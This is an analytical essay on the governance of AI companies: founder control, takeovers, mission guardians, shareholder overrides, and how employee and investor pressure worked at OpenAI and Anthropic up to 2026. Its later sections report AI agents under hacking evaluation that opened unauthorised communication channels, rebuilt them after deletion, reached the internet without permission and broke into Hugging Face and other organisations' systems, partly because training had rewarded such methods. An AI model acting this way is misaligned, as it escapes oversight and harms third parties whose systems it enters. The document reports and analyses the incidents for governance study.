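A takeover of the kind Manne describes requires a bidder who can buy control. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Elon Musk has a claim on about 42% of its profits but holds more than 80% of the votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*). A bidder could buy every share that Musk does not own and still be unable to remove him. At Anthropic, Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google's non-voting stock would become voting stock if they sold it to an unaffiliated buyer. But the founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote, so neither a takeover nor a protest vote could succeed without their support.

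Defenders can point to evidence that founder control entrenches people less than one would expect. Adams and Ferreira studied American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found no sign that chief executives stay longer at those whose shares carry unequal votes. They also review theoretical work suggesting that such shares can make it easier for control to change hands. In an ordinary company, a bidder who wants control must also buy a large claim on future profits. The seller knows more about those profits and may hold out for so high a price that the deal fails. If a small block of stock carries most of the votes, the bidder can gain control while buying a smaller claim on profits, so a dispute over their value is less likely to stop the deal.

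That argument works only if the controller is willing to sell, so it does not apply to a founder who wants to stay and is making a dangerous mistake. The evidence on tenure is also descriptive, as Adams and Ferreira stress, and similar average tenure does not mean that the worst executives leave equally soon.

A better reply is that founders lose money when the share price falls, even if they control the vote. At SpaceX's listing valuation, a 10% fall would cost Musk about $74 billion. Founders also pay staff in stock and may need to sell more of it to raise money. They therefore have strong reasons to avoid anything that lowers the price, although some things that endanger the public may not lower it.

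Companies without a controlling founder are not easy to take over either. Microsoft has one vote per share, but hardly anyone could afford to buy it. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of research on mergers, concludes that the takeover market "produces no meaningful benefits at all", although many scholars expect it to discipline bad managers. Carney's point about potential competition partly answers this, since managers may behave well for fear of a bid that never comes, but they have little to fear if no plausible bidder exists.

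Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists whose work the Harvard chapter builds on, identified a worse problem with takeovers, which is that they can reward harmful conduct. A bidder might plan to raise a careful AI company's profits by cutting its safety work, and offer shareholders $15 a share more than the market price. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,500 by selling, and refusing would make almost no difference to whether the bid succeeds, because there are billions of other shares. Even shareholders who would rather keep the company careful are therefore likely to sell. A board that foresees this may cut the safety work itself to keep bidders away. For this reason, Hart and Zingales list unequal voting rights among the ways a founder can protect a company's principles. Founders who hold a majority of the votes block this pressure as well as Manne's mechanism, so the effect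 of their control on safety depends on what they want.

### What shareholders' returns leave out

The good returns that make shareholders willing to accept founder control are concentrated in technology. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Jay Ritter (2026) compiled returns for more than 9,000 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2024. The table shows average returns over the three years after the close of the first day's trading, or over a shorter period for the newest listings. Ritter matched each company with others of similar market value and ratio of book value to market value.

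| Type of listing | Companies | Average return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several share classes | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one share class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, several share classes | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one share class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

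Technology firms with several share classes did 21 points better than those with one, measured against similar companies. In other industries the gap was less than two points. If unequal votes improved management everywhere, the gap should be larger outside technology. One explanation is that founders can demand extra votes only when investors are very eager to buy in, so the most promising technology companies end up with this structure. A few very successful companies may also have greatly raised the average, which covers 309 companies. Adams and Ferreira reviewed the wider research and consider the effect of unequal votes on a company's value unsettled.

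Even if founder control caused the higher returns, they would show only that it is good for shareholders. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can add $20 billion to its value by releasing a model early, but the early release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and costs everyone else $10 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is about $10 billion for shareholders, who still come out about $10 billion ahead, and $100 billion for everyone else. Traders who knew all this would still bid the share price up. At 1%, the disaster would also be unlikely to appear in three years of returns.

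Defenders reply that a company that harms outsiders faces lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. This is often true for ordinary harms, and expecting these consequences gives a company a reason to prevent harm. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. In the example, they already lose everything in a disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would not change their calculation.

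Competition between AI companies has a similar weakness. Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission guardians to rush into profitable business that companies with guardians turn down on principle. Customers can reward a more careful company, but mainly for qualities they can see, such as reliability. Hirschman noticed that when competing firms share a defect, they may simply trade dissatisfied customers with one another, so none of them loses enough business overall to make it fix the defect.

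### Failures that people notice too late

Markets and employees can put pressure on a company only after someone notices a problem. OpenAI's own engineers took about two months to understand the 2026 break-ins, and investors and customers have much less access to the evidence.

People can also act before they know enough. OpenAI's staff signed their letter within three days, while the law firm that later investigated took about three months. Employees could see that the company was collapsing, but most could not judge whether the directors had been right.

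Defenders reasonably answer that small failures usually come before large ones. The break-ins embarrassed OpenAI without causing a catastrophe, and each such incident gives employees, customers and investors a reason to demand better safeguards. A government inspector might not have noticed the problem any sooner. But the defenders' argument depends on the first serious failure being survivable. In *The OpenAI Governance Crisis*, Andrea Bonime-Blanc (2024) quoted a Microsoft executive's email saying that it would be a fatal error to worry about "things that can be fixed later", then asked about the things that could not be fixed afterward.

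### When pressure can work

Pressure from employees and markets can protect the public if the people with leverage learn of a failure in time, want to correct it and can still undo the damage. The four kinds of governance failure differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Failure | Who notices, and when | Who stands to lose | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disintegrates | Everyone, within days | Staff, investors and customers | Good, although a rush to leave can hasten the collapse |
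| Overseers act rashly | Staff and investors, almost at once | Staff and investors | Good, but the same pressure can reverse a sound decision |
| The company captures its overseers, or its mission drifts | A few insiders, over years | Mainly the public | Poor, because staff and investors may profit |
| One person makes a dangerous decision | People working on the model, perhaps only afterwards | The public, and the company if disaster follows | Good only if staff find out beforehand and refuse together |

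The Brookings piece suggests that AI employees could improve their chances by pressing for an elected representative on the board, or for a works council to advise executives. A representative could object to a release before it happened, without hundreds of colleagues threatening to resign. But employees would choose the representative, and many of them would own stock in the company.

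## The dispute over mission guardians: whether they do too little or too much

Employees and investors often want whatever is most profitable, so a company that means to put safety first needs someone whose first concern is not profit. OpenAI and Anthropic gave that job to mission guardians. Critics doubt that guardians can do it, for opposite reasons. Some expect them to give in to investors and employees. Others fear that guardians who answer to nobody will do something drastic, hurting investors and defeating their own purpose. Both groups cite OpenAI's 2023 crisis as evidence.

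### How a company drifts

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the idea of amoral drift with listed companies in mind. Directors of such companies give up costly principles because they fear a takeover or wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic when both were still private. Neither company faced a takeover threat, and their shareholders had little formal power. The pressure to give up principles came from their need for money, staff and computing power.

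OpenAI's founders said they wanted to develop AI without focusing on profit. But donations could not pay for frontier models, so the company sold investors claims on its future profits. Venture capitalists buy stakes in many young companies and count on one or two great successes to make up for all the failures, so they have a reason to prefer bold strategies to safe ones.

An AI company must also attract researchers that every rival wants. A young company can't pay them fully in cash, and banks rarely lend to a business with such uncertain prospects, so it pays them partly in stock, which gives them more reason to favour risk. An engineer who receives only a salary loses her job if the company fails and gains little if it triples in value, so she has reason to favour caution. But if she also holds $1 million of stock, a bold strategy with a 60% chance of tripling its value and a 40% chance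 of making it worthless would leave her with $1.8 million of stock on average. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between one sale of employees' stock and the next, so its staff had real money at stake.

Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI because it provided servers as well as money. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to the servers.

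Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell, sue or vote. Employees and suppliers can stop the company from operating. If they want growth and the board wants restraint, the board must give in or risk losing the company, including the work that serves its mission.

By the chapter's own account, this explanation of Altman's return is speculative. Even without stock, employees would have had jobs and years of work to protect, so fear of collapse may have been enough to bring him back. The argument is more persuasive about the periods between crises, because directors who have seen one revolt know roughly what staff and suppliers will not accept and may stop proposing it.

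The chapter considers weakening the pressure by giving employees more stock if their company meets safety goals and less if accidents happen. But somebody would have to measure safety, and the board is a poor choice if it may drift too, so the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. Timing is also a problem, because such awards typically pay out after three years and some dangers may take much longer to appear.

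Alternatively, a company could borrow on unusual terms and use the money to pay staff in cash. One proposed bond would need no repayment if the company kept to its social goals. Another would turn into stock if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's shares. The chapter's main objection is that few lenders would accept such terms, and a private company cannot raise the money from the public. A listed company can, so Anthropic could now try such a bond, though somebody would still have to judge whether it had kept its promises.

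The law does little to stop guardians from being too lenient. Apart from the trustees, only the company, its founders and very large shareholders can enforce Anthropic's trust. They might sue trustees who harmed the company, but they would be very unlikely to sue them for allowing an unsafe but profitable product.

### Signs of drift at Anthropic

A later policy change at Anthropic gives some support to these critics' prediction of drift. In February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Fried and Reiter cite, the company said it would no longer pause work on models it classed as dangerous if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. But the stated reason was competition rather than pressure from staff or investors, and a company without a guardian would have faced the same rivals.

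Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so its tone is weak evidence of how the company will behave. The financial commitments he describes are stronger evidence. Before the listing, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can afford a short pause, but it can't honour those contracts without enormous growth, whatever its trustees think of the pace.

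Mission drift is not inevitable, however. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, and as a result it lost business and ended up in a long legal fight.

### Tallarita's doubts

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that any company can solve this problem by redesigning its board. Drawing on the turmoil at OpenAI, he expected even creative structures to "struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash (*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, 2023). Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his "dire warning" that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. Good governance could help for a while, he wrote, but it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

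This applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk had earlier explained that directors usually favour shareholders because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. Anthropic's trust weakens the first incentive because it elects most of the board and can choose directors who care about safety, but those directors still have to raise the capital the company needs. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (November 2026), Frazier discussed with Tallarita what would make the company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

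### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may be too weak, but add that they may also be reckless because they lack two ordinary restraints: investors cannot dismiss them, and nobody can reward them for doing the job well. A company can pay its chief executive more when profits rise, but it cannot write a contract that pays a trustee for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure the result. Guardians must rely on their own idea of the mission. If that idea is foolish, they can both harm investors and set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

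Researchers have found only three companies whose guardians can override investors to protect a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement has publicly broken down at two of them.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and became known for progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was responsible for the social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving, and it could block uses of the trademark it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Nine of its eleven directors chose their own colleagues and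 successors, and Unilever had no right to remove them.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose loss would have devastated the local economy.

The arrangement broke down over Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists had pressed the board to end those sales since about 2014, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, grew more focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also promised that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief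 executive, a Unilever appointee, had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Fried and Reiter think the board's policy could only have meant leaving Israel altogether.

Unilever took most of the blame. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell its securities, Zinger and others sued, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying Unilever shares, urged its chief executive to end the boycott.

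In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. Zinger had been a licensee whose contract was about to expire. As an owner, he could sell the ice cream indefinitely, both in Israel and in the territory where the board had wanted sales to stop. The board sued Unilever the following month, after the deal had closed.

The two sides settled in December 2022 but were back in court by November 2024. In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a separate listed business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. In early 2026, the ousted directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

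### What the guardians cost Unilever

The damage to Unilever is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter say its market value fell by almost $10 billion within days. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, and one of the articles Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They also mention the chief executive's departure, which their source's headline links to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and to Peltz's arrival. According to Gioino, the pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, but selling shares to another investor takes no money out of the company.

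The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is stronger. They wanted the ice cream off the shelves, but their decision helped Zinger to sell it permanently. However, in the 2022 settlement Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year on them for at least ten years. Fried and Reiter count this as money the directors extracted from Unilever, but a director who cared about Palestinian farmers might count it as part of the mission.

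Fried and Reiter argue that the directors were not pursuing the company's mission at all, because the 2000 agreement tied the board to the company's historical causes, such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan". The board said the decision fell within its responsibility for the social mission. If Fried and Reiter are right, guardians with a loosely worded mandate may use it for purposes its drafters never intended. OpenAI's articles don't define "safety and security decisions", so its guardians have a similarly loose mandate.

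### Their reading of OpenAI

In Fried and Reiter's account, OpenAI's directors again caused two kinds of trouble in 2023. They nearly wiped out the investors. When an executive told them that they had no duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The crisis ended with Altman still in charge and most of the directors gone. Researchers whom the press considered most concerned about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either breakdown.

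Fried told Gioino that the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but the company ended up led by Altman, without the directors who cared most about safety. He said he was not calling the directors bad people or even saying that they had done the wrong thing.

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's depends partly on why the directors acted. Fried and Reiter write that the firing was apparently motivated at least in part by safety. The law firm WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety were not the reason, and Murati described her own complaints as purely about management. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives but answer that the harm was the same either way, which is true of the harm to investors. But if the directors mainly wanted a chief executive who told them the truth, the later departure of safety researchers is a poor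 measure of whether they defeated their own purpose. Altman's return is a better measure, and it shows that they failed.

It is also unclear how much the firing contributed to those departures. Sutskever and Murati had both complained about Altman beforehand and might have left anyway.

*Amoral Drift* treats the same week as a case of guardians who were too weak. The two readings are compatible. OpenAI's board had enough power to start a crisis but not enough to win it. The same was true of the board of Ben & Jerry's, whose decision Unilever undid before it took effect. In both cases, the mission was damaged because the guardians lost. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians should have less power, but one could equally conclude that they should have had more, or prepared better before using the power they had.

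### How far the comparison holds

Three companies make a very small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Ben & Jerry's had mission guardians for about 25 years, and OpenAI has combined them with outside investors for about seven. Two breakdowns in 32 company-years is roughly one every 16 company-years, with a wide margin of error. Fried has also disclosed that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, which readers should know, though it doesn't discredit the argument.

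The answer depends heavily on which companies are compared. Guardians of a sort also control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, and neither has had a comparable breakdown. Fried and Reiter exclude both companies because their guardians benefit from profit. The Hershey trust uses its dividends to support a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for research and charity. The exclusion is reasonable, since OpenAI's guardians may have to turn down profit. But it leaves only companies in which mission and profit can conflict, and breakdowns are more likely in those from the start.

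The wider research on foundation-owned companies is more encouraging. According to *Amoral Drift*, it finds these companies fairly profitable and apparently good for society, and it suggests that separating a foundation's directors from the company's managers helps protect the mission. Anthropic's trust has this separation, which OpenAI largely lacks. The same research suggests that guardians do best when they feel like owners, which Anthropic's one-year terms may discourage.

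Rash guardians could do far more damage to an AI company like OpenAI, whose directors controlled the whole company, than to the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose directors controlled only its mission and brand. But guardians who fail to block a dangerous AI model may expose everyone to harm, a risk with no equivalent at an ice-cream maker, while blocking a harmless model loses investors money. Fried and Reiter write from the investors' point of view and say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society.

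Fried and Reiter do not expect another breakdown at OpenAI soon, but they think the 2025 restructuring left the underlying risk in place. On safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. Two facts restrain the guardians for now. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried and Reiter even think the directors may let profit prevail. Their forecast for the next few years is therefore much like that of the critics who fear drift, but their own worry is about the directors' successors, who are not yet known.

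### The case for and against an override

Fried and Reiter's remedy is an override that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. They expect it to work mainly as a threat. Guardians who know that investors can remove them will push for safety but "can't go too far", as Fried told Gioino. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to include such an override.

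Anthropic's trust had such a rule from the start. The trust's legal designers called it a "failsafe" against the trustees in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They planned for the required majority to grow over time because they expected the need for commitment to increase as the technology became more powerful. The founders could also have made the rule harder to use. In early 2026 the seven of them held just under 14% of the stock, enough to block it by themselves if it had required more than about 86% of all shares.

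Investors might dismiss guardians who are right. Fried and Reiter answer that investors are unlikely to object when humanity is really at risk, and that fear of public criticism or government intervention might restrain those who do. This assumes that investors can recognise the danger. The evidence before a disaster will probably be ambiguous, and the executives explaining it to investors will be the ones who want to release the model. Shareholders can also profit from a gamble even when most of the potential harm falls on other people. Fried and Reiter concede that an override would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society".

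Whether an override is worth having depends partly on the value of the sound blocks it would prevent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose guardians block five releases, four of them by mistake, and each mistake costs $20 billion. Suppose also that an override, by deterring or removing the guardians, prevents 90% of the mistaken blocks and has a 30% chance of preventing the sound one. Preventing the mistaken blocks saves $72 billion on average. The average loss from preventing the sound block is $30 billion if that block is worth $100 billion to society, and $300 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. The override therefore does more good than harm only if the sound block is worth less than $240 billion.

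The result also depends on how well investors can tell sound blocks from mistaken ones. If investors overrode 90% of both, the override would do harm once a sound block was worth more than $80 billion. An override therefore suits an ice-cream company much better than a company whose products might cause a catastrophe. It also makes more sense when held by people who understand the risk and don't profit from ignoring it, and most shareholders don't fit that description.

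A narrower override would weaken the guardians less. For instance, shareholders could have the power to reverse a single decision after a delay, but not to dismiss the guardians who made it. Guardians who lost such a vote would still be in office for the next model. The delay would give outsiders time to examine the evidence, but it would also let a rash decision do damage for longer.

### Anthropic after its listing

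When Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, a supermajority of investors could still dismiss Anthropic's trustees. That override apparently no longer exists, so Gioino's headline, which gave the veto to Wall Street, is out of date. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together.

The paper's prediction that Anthropic's trustees are less likely than OpenAI's Foundation to cause a sudden breakdown still looks sound. The trustees can act mainly through the directors they elect and have no general veto over releases. The trust's purposes also include shareholders' interests, so the trustees never have to ignore investors.

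Fried and Reiter credited much of Anthropic's stability to guardians' fear of investors, but outside investors have now lost both the override and the one board seat they used to fill. The trustees have to fear the founders and the staff instead. The founders own a lot of stock, so they share some of the investors' interest in preventing a rash decision. But one of them is the chief executive, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

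The new override therefore gives legal power to some of the people *Amoral Drift* warned about: employees who own stock and are hard to replace. If directors elected by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders and enough of the staff could vote to change the trust, whereas OpenAI's employees in 2023 had to threaten to destroy the company to get their way. Trustees who know this have a reason to avoid the confrontation, so overseers who do too little are now the greater danger at Anthropic.

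That could change if, as Mowshowitz expects, the trust runs the company once enough founders have left. If nobody inherits the founders' part in the override, neither investors nor employees will be able to dismiss the trustees. Anthropic would then have the kind of guardians Fried and Reiter warn against.

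## What employee and investor pressure has changed since 2023

If employees and investors reliably correct governance failures, they should have kept doing so after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI. Between 2024 and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions under pressure, and current or former employees had a part in most of them. Investors visibly pressed for change only in OpenAI's restructuring, where they wanted a more ordinary company rather than a more cautious one.

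### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, left the company. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and then supported his return. The other, Jan Leike, wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

Most people who left OpenAI had said little about it in public, and the journalist Kelsey Piper soon reported one reason in Vox. OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from ever disparaging the company or revealing that they had promised this. Anyone who refused to sign could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused, although he said the stock made up most of his family's wealth.

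Altman apologised the day after the article appeared. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's stock and he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and bore his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

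Former employees won this concession quickly, with documents and a reporter's help. It was also easy for OpenAI to grant, since the company did not have to delay a product or give up revenue. It helps safety indirectly, by freeing people who have seen a problem to describe it to outsiders, who cannot correct a company without that information.

It is harder to show that the resignations changed anything. Before the end of the month, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. But Altman sat on it until September, and the company did not restore the Superalignment team. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the company's restructuring, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, the last shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That count may overstate the loss, because a company can move a team's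 people and duties elsewhere. Still, it fits Hirschman's worry that an organisation changes less once its most dissatisfied members have left.

### Why OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI said it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it said the nonprofit would keep control after all, and it restructured on those terms that October.

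Investors were pushing for the conversion, and part of OpenAI's 2025 funding depended on it, so they cannot explain the retreat. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop the conversion. When OpenAI reversed course, it said it had talked to both offices and listened to civic leaders. Elon Musk was also suing to block the conversion.

Campaigners could not block the plan themselves, but they gave the attorneys general arguments and public attention. In April 2025 a coalition that included academics and former OpenAI employees wrote to both offices asking them to stop it. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Musk's case. Nobody outside the two offices knows how much difference this made. The officials might have demanded the same terms anyway, but with less political cover for resisting one of the country's most valuable companies.

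In the final deal, investors got a route to the stock market and ordinary stock in place of capped returns. The attorneys general got continued nonprofit control and a safety committee with explicit power over releases. Market pressure seems to be why OpenAI restructured at all, and the attorneys general seem to be the main reason the nonprofit still controls it.

The campaigners judge that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent behind them. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The second, Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding such a director. Two finance executives who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards. The campaigners opposed OpenAI's plans from the start, so their assessment deserves some caution, but anyone can check how many directors the boards share.

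### Pressure over military use

Pressure from a customer can work against safety, as it did in Anthropic's dispute with the US government over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal to give way suggests that companies do not always yield to commercial pressure, but the dispute also shows that a customer may punish a company for its caution.

Employees at Google won an earlier fight over military work. In 2018, thousands protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. A correction that depends on employees' anger can lapse once the anger fades or the employees leave.

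### OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. No executive or board had authorized the break-ins. OpenAI's failure was taking too long to understand what its staff had seen.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) sets out the sequence from OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the same channel and decided the test could continue. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI at one point rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their messages, but the agents set up a new channel within days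 of the tests restarting. Only an audit in July revealed how much this mattered. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

The employees who saw the evidence in this case thought it was manageable, so the board was not ignoring a warning from them. Even after the break-in, OpenAI at first saw the problem mainly as one of security, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unintended methods to solve hard tasks. Better security can close the hole an intruder used, but it would not fix the training, which OpenAI found had sometimes rewarded models for this kind of behaviour.

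OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. In early August it paused some work on its next model, Astra, whose hacking skills were much stronger than expected, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). By 18 August it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). On 26 August it published its technical report alongside an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the report, OpenAI promised tighter security for its research systems, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central incident response team.

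About eight weeks passed between the first signs and the public disclosure, and the first pause came less than three weeks after that. Correction was fast once outsiders knew, but they did not know for most of this period.

It is hard to say who forced the changes. State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's office sent a subpoena in the week of the technical report, more than two weeks after the first pause. California did not sue until November. These formal steps came too late to have caused the August pauses, though fear of them may have influenced OpenAI earlier. No investor publicly demanded the pauses.

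OpenAI slowed down for a while as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which gives defenders of market correction some support. The planned listing gave it a strong reason to protect its reputation before an investor asked it to. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that investors have bet so heavily on speed that they will not let the companies slow down. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing public failure, and without that failure the same listing might have been a reason to hurry.

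OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta also reported a break-in by one of its models. The disclosure therefore helped outsiders learn about failures that those companies had missed or kept to themselves.

### Researchers who delayed a model, and three who lost their jobs

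In late September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This episode fits the correction claim better than any other since 2023. Employees saw a risk before release, objected, and got a delay that cost the company sales. They did not need 700 signatures, because the executives were willing to listen. That willingness may not last, since the objection came two months after a scandal, when ignoring it would have looked terrible. The delay was also fairly short, and by early December customers could use a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

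Within days of that decision, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was told in a meeting, but never in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of using access it gave her for recruiting to open an executive's email. She said she had asked its IT staff to remove that access. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

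OpenAI denies this. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A company must be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, and some of what safety researchers know could help attackers. But OpenAI has not given details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

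The dismissals affect other staff regardless of who is right. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that the company would use the affair to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The three were able to publish their letter, which might have cost them their stock under the exit terms that OpenAI abandoned in 2024.

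### A resignation and a warning at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

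If Coxon is right about his colleagues, employee pressure has a weakness that was not apparent in the 2023 revolt, when OpenAI's staff could save their company by threatening to leave it. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is going too fast gains nothing by moving to a rival, and quitting the industry, as Coxon did, leaves it with one fewer cautious person. Refusing to build a dangerous model seems pointless to someone who expects another company to build it a few months later.

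Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. The next day he wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". His statement about the missing plan is better evidence than his percentage, because it concerns work he runs, while the percentage is one person's judgement that nobody can test.

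Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, whereas in 2023 more than 700 people at OpenAI signed a letter within days. Many more at Anthropic may have agreed in private, and the situations differ because OpenAI's staff had a simple demand and a job offer from Microsoft. But the contrast is what one would expect if employees unite more easily to save their company than to slow it down.

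### The promises of September 2026

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He did not cite the resignation as a reason, and he had probably spent more than four days on a plan of that length, but the publicity may have affected when he released it.

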